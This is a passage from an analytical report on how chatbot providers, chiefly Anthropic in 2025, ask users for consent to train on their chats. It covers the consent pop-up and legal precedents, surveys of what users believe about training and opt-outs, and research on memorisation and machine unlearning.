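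A user could also ask a chatbot about the terms. Tao and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have added AI tools that help people search their documents. When Christakis asked all five chatbots about the risk of unpublished ideas leaking to other users, Claude correctly gave the date of Anthropic's policy change, the retention periods and where to find the setting. But chatbots sometimes invent facts, including about their providers' data practices, and a user who hasn't read the terms can't tell when this happens.

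## Anthropic's 2025 request to train on Claude chats

Before September 2025, Anthropic trained on personal chats only in limited cases. The version of its *Privacy Policy* (2025) that took effect on 19 February listed three: Anthropic's systems had flagged the conversation for a safety review, the user had reported it (for example by rating an answer), or the user had explicitly opted in. Anyone else could correctly assume that their chats were not used for training. According to heise online's *Opt-out required* (2025), this restriction had set Anthropic apart from its competitors.

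Anthropic announced a new rule on 28 August 2025 and asked every existing personal user to respond to it. Reporters described the screen in enough detail to compare what users saw with what they needed to know.

### The new terms and the reasons for them

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) covered the free, Pro and Max plans, including use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, through those accounts. It did not cover the versions for workplaces, governments and education, or other companies' software that runs on Claude.

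Anthropic's two main reasons were that users' conversations would help future models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and that they would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats. The second reason is plausible. Anthropic could already train its safety models on flagged chats, but a detector also needs examples of harmless conversations, and the old rule prevented Anthropic from training on most of those.

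Anthropic would keep chats for five years instead of 30 days if users allowed training on them. According to Heise online, the company said that models released at the time had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that consistent data over a longer period makes models more predictable. One development cycle accounts for about two of the five years. The other three make sense only if Anthropic wants to use the same chats for two or three generations of models.

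The original deadline was 28 September, but Anthropic later moved it to 8 October, according to its log of changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The new terms applied to each user from when they accepted them, which could be as early as 28 August.

### What existing users saw

New users made the choice while signing up. Existing users got a pop-up titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", which The Verge described in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025). The pop-up had a large black "Accept" button and, under the title, a short text with the date of the new terms and a note that users could accept them immediately. A line in smaller print asked users to allow "the use of your chats and coding sessions" for training and improving Anthropic's models, and the switch next to it was already on. Users could postpone the decision with a "Not now" button.

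MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) gives the label on the switch as "You can help improve Claude".

A user who clicked "Not now" stayed under the old rule until the deadline, after which she had to choose before she could use Claude again. If she clicked "Accept" without turning off the training switch, she allowed training immediately.

Some of the coverage was unclear about how users gave consent. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) reports that anyone who didn't actively opt out by the deadline would be allowing training. That is true of people who clicked "Accept" but not of people who ignored the pop-up. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* makes the opposite error, reporting that Anthropic would not turn on data collection automatically. Training did require the user to click "Accept", but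 the switch allowing it was on by default.

### What users had to work out

Four facts mattered to the decision, besides the basic one that Anthropic wanted to train on chats.

| Fact | On the screen | In Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Which chats the change covered | "Your chats and coding sessions" | Only new or resumed ones |
| How long Anthropic would keep them | Unclear from the press descriptions | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
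| What deleting a chat would do | Not in the press descriptions | Anthropic would not train on it in future |
| Whether users could change their minds | Instructions that The Decoder calls hard to find | Yes, at any time in the privacy settings |

MacRumors and The Decoder both report the five-year retention period, but neither makes clear whether it appeared in the pop-up or only in the documents it linked to.

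Resuming an old chat may make its earlier messages available for training. Suppose a man asked Claude about his divorce in March 2025, when the policy ruled out training on ordinary chats. In November, with the training setting on, he asks another question in the same chat. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the data Anthropic may use includes "the entire related conversation", so his new question would seem to make the March messages available too. He could avoid this by starting a new chat, but he would need to know the rule to do so.

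That help page also lists rules that a user would be unlikely to guess. Anthropic may train on data from Claude for Chrome, its browser extension. It does not train on incognito chats, even when the switch is on. It also does not train on files in a connected service such as Google Drive, unless the user copies their contents into the conversation.

The 30-day period was confusing even for people who found it. In the October 2025 version of *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic wrote that its back-end systems would keep the chats of people who refused training for up to 30 days. A reader could take this to mean that every chat disappears after a month, or that the 30 days begin when the user deletes a chat. The July 2026 version omits that sentence and gives 30 days only as the time it takes to remove a deleted chat. A user who refused training and never deletes her chats therefore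 can't count on them being gone after a month.

According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, users who turn off the model improvement setting keep their new and stored chats out of future training, but not out of training that has already begun.

Some of the information behind the links was reassuring. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic promises to separate chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using them, and to filter or obscure sensitive data. A cautious user might have agreed to training after reading this, so leaving details off the screen did not always help Anthropic.

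### The argument over the default

The Decoder calls the pop-up a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. It objects that the "Accept" button was large and black while the switch was small and easy to miss, the "Not now" button was faint, and the label presented sharing as a way of helping. The Verge adds that many users might quickly click "Accept" without reading what they were agreeing to.

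The single button is probably the most serious problem. It recorded both a user's acceptance of the updated terms, which was eventually required to keep using Claude, and her decision about training, which she was free to refuse. Refusing took two clicks instead of one. Someone used to clicking past new terms could easily believe she had only accepted the terms.

Long-standing users may have been especially likely to make this mistake. A person who chose Claude because Anthropic didn't train on ordinary chats was right about that in July 2025. If she then clicked "Accept" without noticing the training switch, her belief became a privacy-unsafe error, and nothing in her later conversations would have corrected it. No study has tested this, but it fits the earlier evidence that people fill gaps in their reading with what they already expect.

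In Anthropic's defence, it showed the training switch to every existing user who came back, while at most of its competitors training was on by default and users had to find the setting themselves. Anthropic also sent an email highlighting the main changes, according to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, a report for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Users who refused kept all their features, and those who wanted time to think could put off the decision for several weeks.

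Many people never see a privacy notice, and an unavoidable prompt largely solves that problem. But it also makes the default harder to justify. A service that never asks its users has to pick a setting for them, whereas Anthropic was going to require everyone to answer. It could have offered two equally prominent buttons, one to allow training and one to refuse it, with neither selected. That would have taken users no more time, and their clicks would have been better evidence of what they wanted.

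### The European rule on pre-ticked boxes

The Decoder argues that the design was unlawful in Europe because a pre-checked box does not count as consent. The leading case is *Planet49* (2019), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

In 2013, Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry page had two checkboxes. The first, which entrants had to tick to take part, allowed sponsors to contact them with offers. The second was already ticked and allowed Planet49 to place cookies that tracked their browsing for advertising. A German appeal court accepted the second box, reasoning that the text was clear enough and users would realise that they could untick it.

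The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that consent requires active behaviour, and that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked does not qualify. It added that a company cannot tell in practice whether someone who left the box alone had agreed, because she might not have read the text or even noticed the box. Planet49 also could not rely on users pressing the button to enter the lottery, because consent has to relate specifically to the use of data in question.

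Claude's pop-up was very similar. Its switch was on by default, and the button people pressed was ostensibly about something else. If Anthropic needed European users' consent to train on their chats, clicking "Accept" without touching the switch would very probably not have counted as valid consent.

But *Planet49* defines consent and does not determine when a company needs it. The cookie rules require consent, while general data protection law also allows other grounds. Wheeler reports that Anthropic's revision referred to a "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society. An opt-out can be enough for a company relying on that ground. The Decoder's conclusion that the design clearly fails the European standard assumes that Anthropic was relying on consent, which Wheeler's report gives some reason to doubt.

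The court also held that users asked to consent to cookies must be told how long the cookies will operate, so that they can easily work out the consequences of consenting. It cited a GDPR provision that requires companies to state how long they will store personal data, or how they will decide that period. By that reasoning, the difference between 30 days and five years is important for users to know.

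The court did not decide whether a company may require people to consent to advertising before they can enter a lottery, because the German court had not asked. That question matters less for Claude, since users had to make a choice but could refuse training and keep using Claude.

### The American warning about quiet changes

In 2024, the FTC warned companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the privacy terms.

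The FTC's main precedent was a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. Gateway had promised not to sell or rent customers' information without their consent, then changed its policy. According to the FTC, it kept renting out information it had collected under the old promise, without contacting those customers or drawing attention to the change on its website.

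Anthropic publicly announced the change to its terms, emailed users and showed them a pop-up that they eventually had to answer. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* therefore describes the change poorly as "quiet". Old chats stayed under the old terms unless the user reopened them.

Resumed chats come closest to the FTC's concern, because Anthropic had collected the earlier messages under a stricter promise. But the user had accepted the new terms and then chosen to continue the conversation. Whether that counts as meaningful consent depends on whether the user knew how continuing would affect the earlier messages.

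The warning concerns secrecy and broken promises and, unlike *Planet49*, sets no rule about switches that are on by default. It is broader than *Planet49* in that it applies whether or not a company claims to have consent. It is guidance about how the agency reads existing law, and the phrase "may be" leaves room for argument in any particular case.

### After the deadline

Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy twice, in January and July 2026. It did not report a change to the training default in its log summary of either update. In the July summary, it repeats that users can control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models. *User opt-out right for model training*, from ConductAtlas, an independent archive of companies' terms, still describes training as permitted unless the user opts out.

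Anthropic writes in its log that it trains on chats "if you choose to allow us to", but Wheeler found that the revised policy of August 2025 already allowed training unless users disabled the setting. Only the policy accurately describes what happened for users who left the setting unchanged.

Neither the announcement nor the log gives the share of users who turned training off. That figure would be useful, but it would not show how many people understood the request. To find that out, someone would have had to ask users a few days later whether Anthropic could now train on their chats, and compare the answers with their settings. Without such a test, the notice's effect on users' understanding is unknown.

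## What chatbot users believe happens to their conversations

Several researchers have surveyed chatbot users about what they think companies do with their chats. The most detailed survey, *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), covered 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. Nearly all had used ChatGPT, and about 70% had a university degree. The invitation did not mention privacy, so the survey should not have attracted mainly people who already worried about it.

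Participants saw mock settings screens but no privacy policy, so their answers show what they already believed, not how well they understood a notice. Those beliefs still matter because people who skim a notice tend to rely on their expectations for the parts they didn't read.

### How many people know about training

Of the 211 participants, 160 (75.8%) said that before the survey they had thought about companies training models on users' chats. Only 61 (28.9%) knew they could opt out, and 15 (7.1%) had done so. At least 99 participants had therefore thought about training but did not know they could opt out.

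Malki and colleagues report that three-quarters of the people who knew about the opt-out had not used it. They give the count as 41 out of 61, which is 67%, but this cannot be right because it would mean that 20 people had opted out, and only 15 in the whole survey had. Subtracting those 15 from 61 leaves 46, which is three-quarters, so the 41 is probably a misprint.

Those 46 people make up 22% of the sample, and only they could have left training on deliberately. A company that took an unchanged setting as agreement would have counted 196 of the 211 participants as agreeing.

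Even the 75.8% figure probably overstates participants' knowledge. The survey had already defined model training, asked whether they had ever opted out of it, and shown them a switch for turning it off. It then asked whether they had "ever thought about" the practice, and someone who only vaguely remembered a news story could reasonably say yes.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, found much lower awareness among 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. In June and July 2024, 35.8% knew that companies could train models on what they typed, and 14.1% knew about an opt-out. These people used chatbots more often than many people in the other survey, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the gap. The wording of the question is a likelier reason. Grosse and Ebert asked people what they knew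 and let them answer that they did not know, which 53.8% did.

The most recent figures come from DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026). Of the 1,944 American adults surveyed in June 2026, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo gains if people learn about this training and dislike it, because it runs Duck.ai, which gives people anonymous access to other companies' chatbots. It recommends Duck.ai in the same article.

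| Survey | Who took part | What counted as awareness | Aware of training | Aware of an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malki and colleagues | 211 UK users, at least monthly | Had thought about it before | 76% | 29% |
| Grosse and Ebert | 906 UK users, at least weekly | Knew that it could happen | 36% | 14% |
| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 US adults, including non-users | Knew that most chatbots do it by default | 47% | Not reported |

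DuckDuckGo's 47% is lower than the 76% for several reasons unrelated to its business. Its sample included people who do not use chatbots and have little reason to know. It counted unsure respondents as unaware. It also asked about a more specific fact, since a person can know that some companies train on chats without knowing that most do so unless the user objects. DuckDuckGo does not publish the exact wording of its question, so it is hard to say how much each reason contributed.

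The two lower figures are more useful for judging consent, because a user who has wondered whether companies train on chats may not know that her own chatbot's provider does.

### Where a figure of 76% comes from

Another 76% figure circulates as the share of chatbot users who do not understand the basics of privacy risks. It is easy to confuse with the 75.8% in Malki and colleagues' survey, which is the share of respondents who *had* thought about training.

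The 76% figure for poor understanding comes from *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), which studied 41 people, mostly students and staff from academic computer science circles. The figure appears only in the abstract. It most likely comes from a question about what people did to protect their privacy when they used chatbots. In the results, 32% described no measures and 44% described a limited number, which adds up to 76%. If so, the figure measures how little people did to protect themselves, not how little they understood.

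In contrast, when Ive and colleagues listed three privacy risks in the same survey and asked which ones people knew about, 71% chose at least two. The abstract also reports that 27% lacked understanding of how chatbot providers handle data, but in the body of the paper, 27% is the share of people who mentioned that chatbots store and use it. Neither percentage is a sound estimate of how many chatbot users misunderstand what happens to their chats, and a sample of 41 people from one field would be too small anyway.

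### What people expect an opt-out to do

Malki and colleagues based their mock screens on an invented chatbot called ConvoGenie. Its settings page had a switch labelled "Chat history and training" and options to delete all chats or the whole account. Participants chose what they expected to happen if they turned the switch off.

| Expected result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company stops training on my data, but what the model has already learned stays | 114 | 54% |
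| The company stops training on my data, and what the model has already learned goes too | 76 | 36% |
| The company keeps training on my data | 21 | 10% |

The 54% were right about how these switches normally work, since opting out affects later training but does not change existing models.

Some of the others were probably guessing, but random guesses would fall equally on all three answers, so they could explain at most about 10% of the sample choosing each one. That leaves roughly another quarter of the sample who picked removal because it seemed right to them. The order of the answers may have increased the share choosing removal, because the printed questionnaire lists it first and people who answer quickly sometimes favour the first option.

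Even more people, 53%, expected that deleting all their chats would remove what the model had learned from them. Most of these people expected this to happen immediately or within days. For deleting their account, 54% expected the same result.

These beliefs were not very firm. Later in the survey, 98% of participants agreed that information could remain in a model after someone had deleted the original. At least half of them must have said both that this was possible and that deleting their own chats would prevent it. These answers are consistent if people thought it happened with some chatbots but not with ConvoGenie. More likely, many had never thought about it before and worked out each answer as they were asked.

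### Comparing these mistakes with the Coffee Shop's

The 36% who expected an opt-out to remove past influence made a privacy-unsafe error, while the 10% who expected it to do nothing made a privacy-safe one. These rates look very similar to those in the Coffee Shop experiment, where 35% wrongly thought the company would not sell their data and 7% wrongly thought it would.

The resemblance is suggestive at most, because the two groups had different information. Coffee Shop participants had just seen a table containing the right answer, so their mistakes were failures to take in or remember a term. The ConvoGenie screen gave no information about what the model had already learned, so people had to answer from what they knew about AI.

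The percentages also measure different things. In the Coffee Shop experiment, the 35% and the 7% came from separate groups. People whose policy allowed selling could only make the unsafe error, and people whose policy ruled it out could only make the safe one. In the ConvoGenie question, everyone could make either error, but not both. There is no reason to expect these two kinds of percentage to match, and with samples of this size, a one-point difference between 35% and 36% is due to chance.

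The subjects also differed, since the Coffee Shop quiz was about what a company was allowed to do, while the ConvoGenie question depended on a technical fact about models. Ninety percent of respondents correctly answered whether the company would train on their data from then on, which is the part of the question that most resembles permission. The other 10% were partly right about real chatbots, since OpenAI may still train on a conversation after an opt-out if the user rates one of the chatbot's answers.

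Asking whether companies train on chats at all is closer to asking whether Coffee Shop could sell data. When Grosse and Ebert asked this, only 10.5% believed companies did not, while more than half did not know. The Coffee Shop quiz seems to have given people no way to say they were unsure, so they had to choose. If the unsure people in Grosse and Ebert's survey had also been forced to choose, the share wrongly denying that companies train on chats could have been anywhere from 10.5% to 64%. The Coffee Shop quiz's 35% falls within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible result would.

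Grosse and Ebert's question also could not reveal whether people wrongly believe their chats are used for training, because most chatbot companies do train on chats. To find that error, researchers would have to question people whose chats are not used for training, such as employees with business accounts or Claude users before September 2025, and none of these surveys did so.

None of these studies showed people a chatbot's training notice and then tested what they remembered, as a proper comparison with the Coffee Shop would require. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues came closest. Their ten students could open a description of the training setting, but the researchers did not test what the students understood from it.

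### Why so few people worry about training

Malki and colleagues asked participants how concerned they were about ten scenarios. Training on chats worried them least, with 46.9% not at all concerned and 27.0% only a little concerned.

Perhaps these people understand training and accept it. They get a better chatbot in return, and one person's chats are a tiny part of what a model learns from. Many also withhold their most sensitive information. In the same survey, 93% were not at all willing to share banking details with a chatbot, even for a task that needed them, and 27% had removed personal information from their prompts. One of the students who used the masking panel said he left training on because he had already removed most of the important details.

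Other research also suggests that people see their chats as something they can trade. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users about their willingness to give a chatbot their data in return for more personalized answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average willingness was 63 for chat history, 35 for search history and 17 for email.

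But low concern could also mean that people have not grasped what training can lead to. Malki and colleagues added a definition of model training to their survey because some people in the pilot did not know what it was. They suspect that participants took "training" to mean the ordinary use of customer data to improve an app, and the answers to other scenarios give this some support.

| Scenario | Little or no concern | Quite or very concerned |
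|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on a user's chats | 74% | 9% |
| Information stays in the model after the original is deleted | 46% | 30% |
| A skilled user makes the chatbot reveal other people's data and chats | 34% | 42% |
| Advertisers buy insights from a user's chats about health | 24% | 52% |

More than three times as many people were quite or very concerned when the scenario said that information could stay in the model as when it mentioned only training, even though information can stay in a model only if the company trained on it. People who had already thought through the consequences of training should have answered the two scenarios more similarly.

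The table is not conclusive, though. People can accept an activity and still be alarmed by a description of it going wrong, as most drivers are by a car crash. About a third of participants did not think a chatbot could be made to reveal other people's data, so they may have been rating how bad that would be rather than how likely they thought it was. And 46% had little or no concern about information staying in the model, even after reading a plain description of it.

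False beliefs about the opt-out may also keep concern low. People who think opting out later will remove everything the model has learned from them have less reason to worry now. Malki and colleagues could check this by comparing the 76 people who expected removal with the 114 who did not, but they do not report doing so.

On balance, the evidence suggests that many users have a limited understanding of how their data is used, while a smaller group understands and accepts it. At most 22% of the sample knew about the opt-out and had not used it, so no more than that can have made an informed choice to accept. Some of them may also have misunderstood what the opt-out did. People who did not know they could refuse might well have agreed if asked, but their failure to opt out is not evidence that they would have.

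Some users may also be resigned, although resignation explains inaction better than low concern. In their written comments, 14 participants expressed cynicism or distrust of providers, and one wrote that "not using the app doesn't even protect you". Another complained that "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for". People who feel this way may leave a setting alone while disliking what it allows. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), an interview study of 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support, found that 11 took no steps to protect their privacy. Their reasons included trust, a sense that it was futile, and altruism. Thirteen of the 21 said they never read privacy policies.

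In DuckDuckGo's American survey, 58% of people were uncomfortable with companies training AI on their conversations, including 30% who were very uncomfortable, while only 26% in the British survey were at least moderately concerned. DuckDuckGo's question was about people's own chats, while the British scenario described "a user's chat history", and it is easier to be relaxed about a stranger's data. DuckDuckGo's sample also included people who do not use chatbots, some of whom may avoid them because of this discomfort. The company presents the discomfort as what people feel once they learn about training, but does not say what respondents read before they answered. If they read a list of alarming facts, that would have raised the figure.

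Opinion may also have changed between the surveys. Tran and colleagues cite Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), who analyzed 2.5 million Reddit posts and found that ChatGPT users became more aware of privacy after security incidents and after the launch of features that seemed to threaten it.

### Thinking of a chatbot as a search engine

Malki and colleagues describe a 2024 interview study by Zhang and colleagues in which many ChatGPT users misunderstood how it produced its answers. Some assumed that it worked like a search engine, which made it harder for them to foresee that a model trained on their conversations might memorise what they typed.

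Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, heard the same comparison from people using Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. They watched 20 people, recruited through a London university, look up the health effects of an ingredient and plan a day out. Most thought Copilot searched the web and summarised what it found.

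That is fairly accurate for Copilot, but it explains only where the answer comes from, not what the company does with the question afterwards. A person who thinks of her message as a search may see no reason why a later model would contain any trace of it. One participant did think the assistant taught itself from other people's reactions to its answers, so a person can compare it to a search engine and still believe that it learns in some way.

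None of the 20 participants asked Copilot what would happen to their data. When the interviewers raised the subject, most were unconcerned, and advertising was the only use that drew much objection. Some described a trade-off between privacy and convenience, and firmly chose convenience. Many also believed that giving as much detail as possible would get them better answers. One participant did not realise that a request for halal restaurants could reveal her religion until the interviewer asked about privacy.

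Seymour and colleagues say little about training, so their interviews cannot show how many people hold a particular belief about it. At least some of the interviews are probably older than the publication date suggests, since several participants had used Bard, which Google renamed in early 2024.

### What makes a use of chats acceptable

Tran and colleagues tested how much people care about what a company does with their chats and about whether anyone asked their permission. The study used vignettes, or short invented scenarios, in which someone shares a person's ChatGPT conversations with another organisation. If people cared mainly about how their chats are used, a notice would have to explain the purpose well, whereas a clear request for permission might be enough if they cared mainly about being asked.

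Each of the 300 participants read 30 vignettes. The researchers randomly varied seven details: who received the chats, in which country, for what purpose, what the chats were about, whether the person had been asked or told, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed. Participants rated each use from 0 to 100 on how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them. The average ratings were 38 for appropriateness and 67 for concern.

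| Change in the vignette | Effect on appropriateness | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| Person not told about the collection, instead of asked in advance | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Person told but not asked, instead of asked in advance | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Chats not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (borderline) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Chats used to train future AI models, instead of to improve the user experience | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) |

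The effects are small. If a hospital receives the chats with all three protections (advance consent, anonymity and no identifying details), the model behind these figures predicts an appropriateness rating of about 41, still on the disapproving side of the scale. Without the protections, the predicted rating falls to about 34.

Tran and colleagues conclude that people cared most about being asked in advance and having personal information removed. Their figures do not support the first part of that conclusion. People rated a use almost the same whether they had been asked for consent or only informed, and rated it lower, by four points out of 100, only when they had not been told. This supports notice more than consent, but the support for either is weak. The published table gives a test statistic of −5.42 for the difference between asking and telling, which would make the difference highly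 significant, but the estimate divided by its standard error is about −0.52.

The purpose of sharing chats made no detectable difference. Participants rated training future AI models much like personalised advertising, fighting terrorism or studying the risks of AI. They may have objected to any sharing of their chats, or they may have stopped reading closely, because thirty nearly identical one-paragraph vignettes are tedious. Skimming readers would most easily find the details about consent, anonymity and identifying information, which always came at the end in separate sentences. The purpose came at the end of a long opening sentence, after the recipient and the country. Inattention could also explain why ratings showed no difference between a hospital and an insurance company, since it would be surprising if people truly saw none.

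The high concern in this study is consistent with the low concern about training in the British survey. In every vignette, the chats went to another organisation, whereas a company that trains its own model can keep them in-house. Tran and colleagues' participants also rated the use of their own conversations, which 82% considered sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and more than a third had discussed their finances.

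## What opting out or deleting a chat cannot undo

In the British survey by Malki and colleagues, more than a third of people expected opting out to remove what a model had already learned from them. Neither opting out nor deleting the chat does this. To correct this belief, a notice would have to explain several features of training that a notice about selling profiles can leave out.

### How training differs from selling a profile

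When a social network sells a member's profile, the buyer gets a copy. The member may never get it back, especially if the buyer resells it, but someone could still find and erase it. Training a chatbot on a conversation leaves no such record inside the model. Training changes the model's numbers, and later conversations change the same numbers again, so an engineer cannot pick out and subtract one person's share.

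The buyer of a profile can read all of it. A model will probably never repeat anything from a given chat, but if it does, anyone who uses the model could see it. A buyer also usually wants the profile for a particular purpose, such as choosing advertisements, while a company can use a model in ways nobody had thought of when the user agreed.

Training is milder in one respect, because it doesn't give an outside company a readable file about the person. A notice that said only that training can't be undone would alarm some people more than the evidence justifies.

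### Before and after a training run

Suppose a man asks a chatbot in March how to help his sister, who has been drinking since she lost her teaching job. The provider stores the chat, copies it into a training set in May, trains a model in June and July, and releases the model in September. The dates are invented, but the table follows Anthropic's published rule. Opting out keeps chats out of future training, but not out of a training run that has already begun.

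| What he does | Is the chat still stored? | Does it influence the September model? |
|---|---|---|
| Opts out in April | Yes | No |
| Deletes the chat in April | No, with some exceptions | No |
| Opts out in late June | Yes | Yes |
| Opts out in October | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the chat in October | No, with some exceptions | Yes |

All five choices should keep the chat out of later training runs, unless an exception applies, such as the one for feedback. The rule is less clear about late May, when the provider has copied the chat but not started training. Its wording suggests that the provider should remove the chat from the training set, but the man could not check whether it did.

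Other providers have the same limit. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a paper on privacy risks in language models, report that xAI cannot remove data from Grok's models after processing it.

The chat's influence may end when the company retires the September model, if it trains the replacement from scratch. If it builds the replacement by training the old model further, some of the influence probably survives. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that a medical model, after further training, could still reproduce about 70% of the passages it had memorised before.

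### How often models repeat their training text

A model has memorised a passage from its training data if it has stored the passage and can reproduce it. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured memorisation on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They trained small models on a million short passages in a single pass, then checked which passages each model could reproduce word for word. One model with 1.4 billion parameters reproduced 4.1% of the WildChat passages, compared with 0.015% of passages from ordinary web pages.

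Much of the four percent that was memorised seems to be text that many chats share, such as templates. In the largest group of memorised chat passages, runs of eight tokens (words or fragments of words) turned up a median of about 5,100 times elsewhere in the data, compared with 105 for similar passages that the model had not memorised. The man's account of his sister, written once in his own words, is therefore much less likely than average to be memorised, though the experiment gives no separate rate for messages like his.

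Among models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size went with roughly 2.5 to 7 times as much memorised text, depending on the data. The experiment can't show whether this continues in the largest commercial models. It also required the original passages, so it measured how much text a model had stored, which is more than other users would come across.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They prompted the models with everyday sentences, or sentences on subjects close to the training data, and searched all of that data for matches to the outputs. Between 0.4% and 2.8% of the outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens (about 35 to 40 words) copied from the training data. In tests designed to draw out training text, the figure was 9% to 14%.

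Much of what the models copied was standard text, such as licence notices and Bible passages. The rates also count repeats of any training text, so the chance that an answer repeats one particular person's chat is far smaller. However, the researchers tested models before the further training that turns them into chatbots, and they warn that this training could raise or lower the rates.

An average can also hide people at much higher risk. *TRAP* (2026), a study of memorisation in models trained on sensitive data, cites an audit of medical imaging models that tested whether it was possible to tell whose scans had been used in training. The test did little better than chance overall, but it was almost always right for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups. Scans are not chats, but an average may also understate the risk to a chatbot user with a rare illness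 or an unusual job.

Providers can reduce memorisation by filtering chats before training. When Borkar and colleagues removed the tenth of WildChat passages that their software rated most likely to be memorised, the memorisation rate in a second model fell from 4.9% to 2.9%. Removing a random tenth lowered it only to 4.5%. The same filter almost eliminated memorisation of web pages and books, so it works less well on chats. Stopping training early also removes much, but not all, of the leakage, according to *TRAP*.

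The risk of a model exposing a chat also depends on the kind of training the chat was used for. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a review, describes research which found that text memorised from examples usually remained memorised after later training on people's ratings. The research found very little sign that models memorised the data used in the ratings stage. A provider that used a chat only to learn which answers people prefer would therefore probably run less risk of exposing it. Users normally can't tell which kind of training their chats are used for.

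### Being read and being learned from

An employee or contractor who opens a stored chat sees all of it, whereas a model that has memorised part of a chat might reproduce a sentence or two. Providers do not state in their terms what share of chats staff read, so there is no good estimate of how likely any one user's chats are to be read. Staff may still read a user's chats after the user opts out of training, and deleting a chat helps only if the user does it before a reviewer gets a copy.

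Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers pay too much attention to memorisation compared with more immediate dangers. They found that 92% of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection of chats. That figure combines two subjects, and the number of papers on a risk does not measure how dangerous it is. But their argument is persuasive for chatbot users, because a stored chat is complete and readable, whereas a passage that a model repeats is usually neither private nor traceable to anyone.

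The remaining possibility is that the chat influences the model but nobody can recover it. This is close to certain for any chat that a company trains on, and for most people it is the least harmful outcome. One conversation among millions changes the model very little, and no stranger learns about the man's sister from it. He might still object to the use itself, for instance because he doesn't want to help build a particular company's product, and the low rate of memorisation would not address that objection.

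The phrase "we may use your chats to improve our models" in a notice covers all of this. Someone who worries about strangers reading her chats would need different information from someone who objects to contributing at all, and a single switch for training doesn't fully satisfy either of them.

### Trying to make a model forget

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a model after training. The standard for success is a model trained from scratch without that data. Exact unlearning requires the altered model to be statistically indistinguishable from the retrained one, which is much more demanding than requiring it to answer a list of test questions correctly.

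The surest way to remove a deleted chat from a model is to retrain the model without it, but a single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). A company could not do that each time somebody deleted a chat. It could collect deletion requests and leave those chats out of its next model, which is roughly what an opt-out already achieves.

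Researchers have therefore looked for ways to adjust the existing model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, describe most of these methods as attempts to make a sum like this as small as possible:

*a* × *F* + *b* × *R*

Here *F* falls as the model loses the unwanted text, *R* rises as it gets worse at everything else, and *a* and *b* set the balance between *F* and *R*. Some methods also penalise large changes to the model.

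The methods differ mainly in how they define *F*. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, shifting the numbers to make the unwanted text less probable. Other methods train the model to give a substitute answer, such as "I don't know", or disrupt the patterns inside the model that represent the information. Another approach tries to identify and subtract the part of the numbers responsible for the unwanted behaviour.

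Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested 19 methods for making a model forget personal details from the emails of employees at the American energy company Enron. Most methods mainly changed the last stages of the model's computation and left traces of the details in the middle stages, so further training could bring the details back. Methods that pushed the model away from the old answer held up better than those that taught it a substitute. Even with a method the researchers designed to reach deeper into the model, about 30% of the details were still recoverable in their hardest test.

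Removing some people's details from the model could also make it forget other people's details, in a pattern that would be hard to explain to a user. The effect was stronger when both sets of details pushed the model's parameters in similar directions (r = 0.73). It was almost unrelated to whether the people had emailed each other (r = −0.04).

Good results on standard tests can therefore mislead. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) questions whether a high score means the information is inaccessible, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns of a false sense of progress. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but current solutions are immature. Malki and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no company had widely used unlearning for large language models.

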